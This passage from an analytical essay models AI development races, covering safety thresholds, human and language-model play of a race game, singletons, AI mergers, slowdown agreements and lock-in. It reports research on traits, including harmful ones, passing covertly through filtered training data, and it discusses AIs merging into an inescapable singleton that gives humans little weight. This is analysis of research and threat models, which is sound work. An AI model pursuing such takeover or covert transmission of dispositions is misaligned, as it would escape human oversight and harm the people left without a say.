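The first threshold also depends only on the racers' own payoffs. *To regulate or not* reports the same results when a disaster also harms the other companies in the race. People outside the race could still reasonably object to a 30% chance of disaster, even though that risk is worth taking in the model.

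### Long races

If W is a million, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per step and market income decides the outcome. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no inspections, the payoffs per round before any disaster are:

| | Against a safe company | Against an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Two safe companies now do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 0.5. (The condition in the 2019 preprint gives 0.58, because it uses the 2.4 that an unsafe company earns against a safe one.) Selection favours always being safe over always being unsafe when p is above 0.64, but the threshold for conditional safety is only 0.25. A conditionally safe company loses income to an unsafe rival in the first round and then matches it, so reciprocity works in a long race even though it fails in a short one. Inspections also become effective, and if they catch half of all unsafe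 development, selection favours always being safe at any level of p.

When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, selection favours conditional safety although both companies would earn more by skipping safety. *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging companies to take risks in cases like this. However, the lower limit of 0.25 depends on which companies bear the risk of disaster. A conditionally safe company with an unsafe rival skips safety in almost every round, yet the payoff table applies the risk only to the rival. If the risk applied to both, the lower limit would rise to 0.5 and this range would disappear.

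"Short" and "long" describe the size of the prize relative to income along the way, not the number of years. In the example, the prize per step equals b when W is 2,500. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later study of the same model, uses 100 steps for a short race and a million for a long one. If each step were a flagship release that took eight weeks, these races would last about 15 and 150,000 years. But a 100-step race would behave like a long one if the prize were 100 instead of 10,000.

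Han and colleagues infer that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could make companies less careful. In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

The favourable result for long races assumes that companies do not change their behaviour near the finish, since none of the three strategies allows it. Suppose two conditionally safe companies are level with one step left out of a million. If both stay safe, they get 5,000 each. If one skips safety on the last step, it finishes first and gets 10,000. The model makes the risk of disaster proportional to the share of unsafe steps, so this adds less than one in a million to its risk. So if companies can see the finish, they may skip safety at the end of a long race, as in a short one, and backward induction gives them a reason to start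 even earlier.

### One race or many

The model describes a single race, but its forecast comes from a population that keeps racing forever. In the simulations, 100 companies meet in pairs. A company compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the other company's payoff minus its own and β is the intensity of selection. Occasionally a company tries a new strategy at random. The forecast is the share of time that the population spends with each strategy in the long run. For a short race with s = 1.5 and p = 0.75, Han and colleagues get 81% always unsafe, 10% always safe and 9% conditionally safe. The 81% is not the probability that the companies in one particular race will be unsafe.

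Unsafe companies can also take a long time to spread through a population. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.01, the value they use, unsafe companies need about 110 comparisons per company to go from 1% to 99% of the population. If each company makes one comparison after each race, this takes about 110 races, but there may be only one race if the first winner gains lasting supremacy.

The thresholds also depend on whether companies race again. Because the model uses average payoff per round, a company gains by finishing sooner even if the prize is the same. This makes sense for a company that can start another race straight away. In a race held only once, the total payoff may matter more. By that measure, two safe companies would do better than two unsafe ones at any p above zero, and the second threshold would be two thirds whatever the value of s. Skipping safety could then benefit both companies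 only if they valued getting the prize early.

For a single race, the second threshold is best read as describing incentives. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by skipping safety when p is below the threshold, and it can work this out without any evolutionary selection. The long-run distribution is more useful if companies run many smaller races, in different fields or for successive products, and copy whatever worked in earlier ones. It could then describe the habits that companies bring to a decisive race.

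### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar game. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in one race. A safe choice moved the company 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were the same as in the long-race table, but the prize was 100 units, worth £2. This was a short race because it lasted nine rounds on average and the prize was worth much more per round than the market.

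The winner could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Participants never knew which round would be the last, so the experiment does not test how people behave when they know the race is about to end.

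When players can use conditional strategies, always choosing safe is not an equilibrium of this game at any of the three risk levels. Two players who always choose safe get 59 each in a nine-round race. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses unsafe once and then stays safe beats an always-safe opponent by half a step. That player has a 10% risk of losing everything and an expected payoff of about 99.

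At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies start with an unsafe choice, and two players who use them choose unsafely throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium is conditional safety. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the risk. With strong selection, the predicted share of unsafe choices therefore falls from nearly 100% at a maximum risk of 60% to nearly zero at 90%.

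The participants did not change their behaviour in this way. From the second round on, they chose unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. They had also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

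The researchers added the 10% level later, and participants there chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other two levels was barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction). However, 69% of participants at the 10% level were South African, compared with 23% and 43% at the other two, and the difference in unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

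The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In these exploratory analyses, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the specification. Falling behind gives the paper its title, but the evidence for its effect is less robust. When both players had just chosen safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was significant only when the regression included the player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.11 without it). When a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect of being further behind was the opposite. In the preregistered type of regression, neither the opponent's move nor the player's position was significant at the 5% level.

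Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. The best fit had weak selection (β = 0.01) and a lot of noise, with a 5% chance of trying a random strategy. At that selection strength, a player who sees another earn 50 units more copies it with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. If the model's four strategies were equally common, players would choose unsafe half the time, so weak selection is enough to reach the observed 56% to 64%. The fit uses only three data points, one for each risk level, which is too few to show that people learned in the way the model assumes.

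The participants also could not learn from other races, because each played only one. Companies in a one-off race would be in a similar position, and an equilibrium that emerges after many races could be a poor guide to their behavior. But the companies would have more time to think and much more at stake than a few pounds.

### How language models play it

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models that August. Each model played against a copy of itself. Although the subtitle refers to frontier models, five of the seven were small or fast versions. The table shows how often each chose unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged across the three risk levels:

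| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as the humans, but its opponent's previous move was a much weaker predictor of its choices than of theirs. The models differed from one another in their response to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60% and then 90%, Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100% to 72% and then 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

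Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It was unsafe 33% of the time on average, which implies that it was also mostly safe at a maximum risk of 60%, where the equilibrium prediction is almost entirely unsafe play. Playing unsafe at low risk and safe at higher risk is the best policy for two players who always act alike. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players expect a payoff of 61 each and two safe players 59, but at 60% the unsafe players expect only 27. In Alger and Weibull's terms, playing against a copy means an assortativity of 1. The result does not show how Opus would behave against a different company's model, or whether it chose its moves by this reasoning.

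Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive across six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98 points, whereas changing the maximum risk in the game moved its rate by no more than about 8 points. A developer could therefore change how such a model races with a sentence in its prompt, without waiting for selection.

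The two small GPT models did not become steadily more unsafe as the number of players grew. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that more companies make safety harder to sustain. The payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

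It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. A low rate of unsafe choices could come from weighing the risk, from mistakes in the arithmetic, or from a tendency to avoid an option called "Unsafe".

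## Dominance, merger and agreed halts

Competition among AI developers could end if one gains a lead the others can't overcome, if competitors merge, or if developers or governments agree to stop. If it ends before selection reaches an equilibrium, the values that last will depend on who was still competing and how the competition ended.

### The chance of reaching an equilibrium

Suppose competition is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted. If the hazard, or rate of ending, is h per year, the chance that competition lasts at least T years is

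e^(−hT)

With h = 0.2, competition lasts five years on average, and the chance that it lasts long enough to reach an equilibrium ten years away is only 14%. The table shows the formula applied to the 92 rounds of the earlier example.

| One round | Time for 92 rounds | Chance if h = 0.05 | Chance if h = 0.2 | Chance if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of lead on Epoch's index | 12 years | 55% | 9% | 0.2% |
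| Flagship release by any of seven developers | 2 years | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| Nightly selection of prompts | 3 months | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Nobody knows the hazard for AI, but only its size relative to the speed of selection matters. If a type starts with a share x₀ and has a growth advantage of s per year, the chance that it reaches half the population before competition ends is

[x₀/(1 − x₀)]^(h/s)

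For a type that starts at 1%, the chance is 63% if the selection rate s is ten times the hazard h, and 1% if they are equal. If AI tools doubled both, the chance would stay the same.

The total hazard of the competition ending is the sum of the hazards of each kind of ending. If the yearly hazard is 0.1 for dominance, 0.02 for merger and 0.08 for an agreed halt, the total is 0.2, and half of all endings come from dominance. The total may also rise as AI becomes more capable. If it starts at 0.05 and grows by 0.03 a year, the competition has a 14% chance of lasting ten years, the same as with a constant hazard of 0.2. Its chance of lasting five years is 54%, compared with 37% under the constant hazard.

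These formulas treat every ending as an absorbing state. But a pause might lapse after a year and so only delay selection, and a dominant company might lose its position.

### How a lead can become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or an AI system. One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as technological and general superiority great enough to achieve "complete world domination".

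Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models an economic version of this idea. Two economies, a leader and a follower, both use AI that can replace human workers. Let x be the technology gap, which measures how much better the leader's AI is, and z the deployment gap, which measures how much more the leader uses it. Both are logarithms of ratios, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. Once any initial head start is over, and if there is enough hardware, the gaps change according to

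dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

The technology gap would close at rate a by itself, as the follower imitates the leader, and the deployment gap would close at rate b. The other two terms work in the leader's favour. Using AI more widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI finds more uses (ρ). If a and b are positive, a lead grows when

βρ > ab

Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and the two gaps start equal. If β and ρ are 0.1, the gaps halve every seven years. If β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps double every seven years, even though the follower imitates the leader just as fast.

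AI could also speed up AI research so much that a technology lead increases by itself. In that case a is negative, and the lead grows whatever the other values are. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. Let c be the rate at which a hardware gap would close by itself, and μ the rate at which an income gap widens it. If investment responds quickly, Sytsma's condition for a growing lead becomes

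μ(a + β) > ac

With a = c = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the lead grows if μ is above 0.08. On Sytsma's scale, that means putting about an additional 8% of national income into AI infrastructure every year. If β is 0.9, less than 4% is enough for the lead to grow.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader's advantage faded in about a fifth of them and grew to a 100-fold income gap within 20 years in about half. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the parameter *a* from between −0.5 and 0.3, so it was negative in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs could not converge. They made up 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Leads also grew in roughly 650 runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 82 of those reached a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

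Even with an intelligence explosion, reaching the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average, which leaves time for competition to end in another way. Sytsma also tested ways the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response, which slowed the leader's research and access to hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one.

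Sytsma does not regard a decisive economic advantage as permanent, since conditions can change. He also notes that a lead that grows without limit in the model could level off at a very large size if followers caught up faster as the gap widened. Applying the model to companies would also require accounting for governments, which can restrict a company even as its lead grows. A company's advantage would be decisive in Bostrom's sense only if it could overcome governments as well as competitors.

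### Followers that trail by months

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute argues in an opinion piece, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain lasting dominance, because Chinese developers usually trail American ones by only months. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, which also suggests that followers can keep up. The newsletter writer Alberto disagrees in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where he says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have moved so far ahead that other companies will find it hard to catch up.

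When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in time means a larger gap in capability. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, a developer four months behind has a model about 80% as capable as the leader's. If capability doubles every two months, the same developer's model is only a quarter as capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more of the work of building its successors. If he is right, past lags are a poor guide to whether a lead will last.

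Drexel also points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States did not use those years to take over the world, which shows that an actor can have an enormous advantage without creating a singleton. However, an AI developer might be able to use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up, for instance by disabling their computers, with much less damage than a nuclear war would cause.

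### The winner's values

If dominance comes early, the winner's values are mostly the ones its developer happened to give it. Suppose one of five developers builds AI with values A and the other four with values B. If all five are equally likely to make the decisive breakthrough first, there is a 20% chance that the winner has values A. If values A let a developer work fast enough to double its chance of a breakthrough at any given moment, that figure rises to 2/6, or 33%. If they halve the developer's chance, it falls to 11%.

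Selection still acts here, but only once, and it favours whatever speeds up research, which may include skipping safety work. Values that give no advantage in the race could also win by luck, and no later round would correct the result.

After a singleton forms, evolutionary stability no longer explains why its values persist. They could persist even if alternatives would do better, because the singleton can stop anyone from trying them. But the developer could redesign its system after winning, so the end of competition does not guarantee that the winner's values will stay the same.

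Those values also would not automatically spread to everyone who uses the technology. Drexel gives the example of the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control. China still built a system of surveillance and censorship on it.

### When competitors become one

In his talk on competition among many AIs, Beren Millidge also considered whether they would remain separate. Two people who cooperate are still two people, whereas AIs might combine into one system with a mixture of both their goals. The merged system could maximize

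wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well it achieves each original AI's goals, and w is the weight on the first.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staplers, and they control 100 units of resources between them. If each goal's value rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, a merged system that gives paperclips a weight of w and staplers a weight of 1 − w spends 100w units on paperclips and the rest on staplers. If a fight would leave each AI with 30 units, both gain from merging at any w between 0.3 and 0.7. If a fight would leave the first AI with 50 units and the second with 10, both gain at any w between 0.5 and 0.9. The merged system's goals therefore depend on how much power each AI has when they merge.

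Millidge finds this more hopeful than the rise of a single AI. A system that becomes dominant alone could have any values, including wanting only paperclips. One that grows by attracting members has to offer each member something that member wants, so he expects its values to be some combination of theirs. But this protects only those whose agreement the system needs. In the example, an AI that would end up with almost nothing after a fight would accept a weight close to zero, and humans could be in the same position.

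Merging also turns separate players into one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a merged pair controls both moves and compares the total payoffs, which are 10 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 9 if only one defects. It therefore chooses cooperation, although defection is the only ESS of the single-round game. The ESS conditions then apply only to the pair's dealings with outsiders.

A merger can also remove the variation that selection acts on. If a model that admits its mistakes 60% of the time merges with one that does so 40% of the time, and the result does so 50% of the time, the average stays the same, but selection can no longer favor one model over the other.

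Millidge compares merging to the evolution of single cells into animals. Human empires stopped growing partly because rulers had to rely on generals and officials with their own aims. An AI could send out copies of itself instead, so it might grow much larger before coordination became too difficult. If joining the largest system became more attractive than staying outside it, the process could end in a singleton, which Millidge thinks would be impossible to leave.

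He also gives reasons why it might not go that far. Parts of a merged system could start copying themselves at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do. AIs might combine for some purposes and then separate, like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. Distance is another limit. Messages cannot travel faster than light, so parts of a system around different stars would have to act alone for years at a time, and their goals could drift apart.

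Companies can merge too, but this ends competition only if no rival is left. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor in 2026 did not combine two leading developers of frontier models. If two of the three companies that have led Epoch AI's index merged, harming a rival would become more rewarding, because either of the two remaining companies could gain on the other by doing anything that hurt its rival more than itself. The buyer could also retire the other company's models, and their values would disappear even if customers preferred them.

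### Agreements to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The blogger Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter requests a way to coordinate in future and does not call for a slower pace now.

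Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly see a need to slow down, but that none of them can risk doing it alone. This could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would rather race ahead while the others slow down, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, so an agreement mainly needs proof that the others have slowed down.

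In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, although he warns that some of this coordination faces legal obstacles and needs government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

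Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators could make it easier to sustain an agreement that restricts competition, though they don't restrict competition themselves.

An agreement among the developers to slow down can be modelled as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. A developer that secretly continues at full speed gets 7 per round instead of 5 until the others find out. They then all resume racing, and it gets 3. It gains 2 per round before discovery and loses 2 per round afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if competition will probably end before the others find out. With a constant hazard h per year that competition ends, the agreement holds if discovery takes less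 than 0.69/h years. This is about three and a half years if h is 0.2 and about four months if h is 2. These payoffs leave out the possibility that the cheater wins the whole race. If that could happen, the others would have to discover cheating sooner for the agreement to hold.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than Amodei proposed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The United States also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it does not limit what anyone builds. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese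 state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Existing government powers have had a more direct effect. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials concluded that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use particular models and when, but left companies free to compete in research.

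In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further by requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier model development more generally. But he still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and under his proposals competition would continue at a slower pace.

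The effect of a halt or slowdown on selection depends on which activity it limits. If developers stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, customers would still choose between them. A model with the advantage of 0.32 per month from the earlier user-retention example would grow from 1% to about 96% of users during a two-year halt. Without new releases to interrupt it, selection among the existing models could come close to an equilibrium.

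Restrictions on release would leave customers with no influence on the most advanced systems, while companies kept racing to build them. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports.

A speed limit on research could also give customers more time to influence AI before competition ends. When the hazard of competition ending is 0.2 per year, a type that starts at 1% of the population with an advantage of 1 per year has a 40% chance of reaching half in time. If slower research halved the hazard without weakening customers' choices, the chance would rise to 63%.

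## Increasing returns and the lock-in of early choices

A slower race gives customers more influence over AI only if later choices can still outweigh earlier ones. Under increasing returns, an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so a small early lead can grow until nobody has a reason to choose anything else. The outcome is then path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order of early events as well as the payoffs. It is locked in if it persists because switching has become difficult or impossible.

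### Urns with feedback

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. This is called a Pólya urn. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with a probability of one third. After any number of draws, all possible numbers of red balls are equally likely. The share of red eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

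Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe a more general version in which customers choose between products. If k people have already chosen a product, the next customer chooses it with a probability proportional to

αk^β

Here α is the product's own attractiveness and β is the strength of the feedback. The Pólya urn has β = 1 and equal values of α. With β = 2, drawing a red ball first makes the odds of red on the next draw 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and drawing a second red ball makes them 9 to 1.

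| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second draw matches the first | 67% | 80% |
| Third draw matches, if the first two did | 75% | 90% |
| First colour ends up ahead | 75% | 88% |
| First colour ends up ahead, if the first two draws match | 88% | 98% |
| First colour gets every ball ever added | 0% | 54% |

Whenever β is above 1, as with β = 2, one colour gets every ball after some finite number of draws. If β is below 1 and the products are equally attractive, their shares even out whatever happened at the start, so a forecaster can ignore history. But the shares may even out very slowly. With β = 0.9, the total number of customers must eventually grow about 1,000-fold to halve an imbalance.

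In a large market with β above 1, even a tiny lead matters. If β is 2 and two equally attractive products have 10,041 and 9,959 customers, the leader has about an 84% chance of taking over, according to a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite.

A better product can also lose. If one product is twice as attractive as the other, β is 2 and each starts with one customer, the better one takes over the market 80% of the time. In a market that is already large, its share tends to grow only if it starts above one third, a threshold that acts like the invasion barrier of an ESS. If it has 40 customers and its rival has 100, the odds of the next customer choosing it are 2 × 40² to 100², or about 1 to 3. These odds are lower than the current ratio of 40 to 100, so its share tends to fall.

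Customers who arrive together cannot respond to each other's choices. In *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018), many balls arrive at each step. If β is above 1, one bin still gets all but a negligible share of the balls, but the others may keep receiving a few if the batches grow fast enough.

Applying these results to AI would require estimating β, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that feedback functions are barely measurable in real systems. A developer with more users may gain revenue and data that improve its next model, but this alone does not show that the feedback is stronger than proportional.

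### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur derived lock-in from individual choices in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). He first set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter chooses the technology that offers them the higher return when they arrive, and keeps it.

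Suppose people of the first type get 8 from technology A and 2.5 from technology B, and people of the second type get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. At first, everyone follows their own preference. But once B leads by six adopters, even people who prefer A get more from B. Everyone then chooses B, and its lead can only grow. The same happens if A gets six ahead.

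Until one technology locks in, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. This takes 36 adopters on average. Each technology is equally likely to win at the start, but if A gets three ahead, its chance of winning rises to 75%. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. If adoption has no effect on payoffs, or lowers them, the order of arrival stops mattering and the two shares approach one half.

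The worse technology may win. Suppose all adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 5 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The 21st adopter gets 30 from A but would have got 65 from B if the first 20 had chosen it. A small subsidy for B would make no difference, because B has no adopters and is still worth only 5.

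A company that owned B could have prevented this by paying the first adopter slightly more than 5 and the second slightly more than 2, because the third would then choose B without payment. Once 20 people have adopted A, the company would have to pay nine customers a total of about 117. Arthur excluded such payments by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. He also assumed that adopters cannot wait and that their payoffs do not depend on later adoption. In the 1989 article, he found that lock-in can become more likely when adopters have rational expectations about what others will choose. If the benefits of adoption eventually level off, lock-in may not occur and both technologies may survive.

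### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David explained that Christopher Sholes developed the layout around 1870 to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Newer designs soon avoided the jamming problem, and some used a layout that put the most common letters in one row. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

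David attributed this to touch typing, which began on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Employers wanted keyboards that typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could switch layouts cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers built machines to suit the typists. David compared the process to a Pólya urn with increasing returns and concluded that it had led the industry to standardise on the wrong system.

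His evidence that QWERTY was inferior included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's keyboard layout, which suggested that the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, and summarised their case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was alone enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

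A later study for the US government's General Services Administration reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who trained on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests between QWERTY and other keyboards, so QWERTY did not win for lack of alternatives. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs and the technical problems of the time.

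This evidence seriously weakens QWERTY as an example of a bad outcome, but it does not show that QWERTY would have won regardless of what happened in the 1880s. Early events could have decided between two equally good layouts. The government study also tested people who already knew QWERTY, so it is better evidence about whether they should switch than about which layout a beginner should learn.

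Showing that an inferior outcome persisted requires a fair comparison with an alternative that was available at the time and had been developed to a similar degree. It also requires evidence that different early events would have led to that alternative. David later acknowledged that judging the economic importance of path dependence raises difficult questions about what would otherwise have happened.

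Even then, staying with the inferior option can be sensible if the losses from switching outweigh the gains. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a 1973 study in which 104 hours of training on Dvorak made six typists 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY. Someone who types for 500 hours a year would save about 13 hours a year and need eight years to recover the training time. Staying would be a coordination failure if everyone could be better off overall by switching together, but nobody could by switching alone.

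### Replaying evolution

Biologists can test path dependence more directly, because they can restart evolution from frozen samples. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. They fed on glucose, but their liquid medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so.

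In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported experiments to find out why. If the ability to use citrate needed only one extremely rare mutation, cells from any stage of the population's history should have been about equally likely to acquire it. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original type or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. An earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the later one more likely.

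The result also depended on how the experiment selected for citrate use. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions where using citrate gave a much greater advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some in as few as 12 generations. History therefore mattered much less when selection for citrate use was strong and direct.

In a 1995 experiment, Michael Travisano and colleagues moved descendants of Lenski's 12 populations from glucose to maltose, another sugar. The populations initially differed in how well they grew on maltose, but 1,000 generations of adaptation removed most of these differences. Differences in cell size, which had less effect on growth, were more persistent.

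In a 2018 review of replay experiments, Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos found that separate populations often evolve in parallel, especially in overall performance. Closely related lineages evolve in the same way surprisingly often, but different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge. If AI is similar, competing developers' models may converge on the abilities customers pay for but keep different values, as long as those values have little effect on sales. A developer could test this by training several new lineages from an early version of a model under the same commercial goals.

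### Inheritance through training data

When a developer trains a new model on text that an older model wrote, the new model can inherit dispositions that nobody chose to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2025 paper on what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those sequences, which contained no mention of owls. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

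Harmful traits also spread this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. A developer could therefore pass on a harmful disposition even after filtering the training data for objectionable content.

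The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Traits are therefore more likely to pass this way within one developer's lineage than between rivals, and a developer may be able to interrupt the inheritance by starting from a new base model. The experiments did not test a long series of successors, so they show that traits can pass to the next model but not that they persist across many generations.

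Inheritance can also delay change without locking anything in. If each model takes 90% of a disposition from its predecessor and 10% from the developer's current target, half the gap between the disposition and the target closes in about seven releases, which takes about a year if there is a release every eight weeks. The disposition would be harder to change if the target also moved towards it, for instance because the developer used the old model to judge the new one's answers.

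### Switching costs

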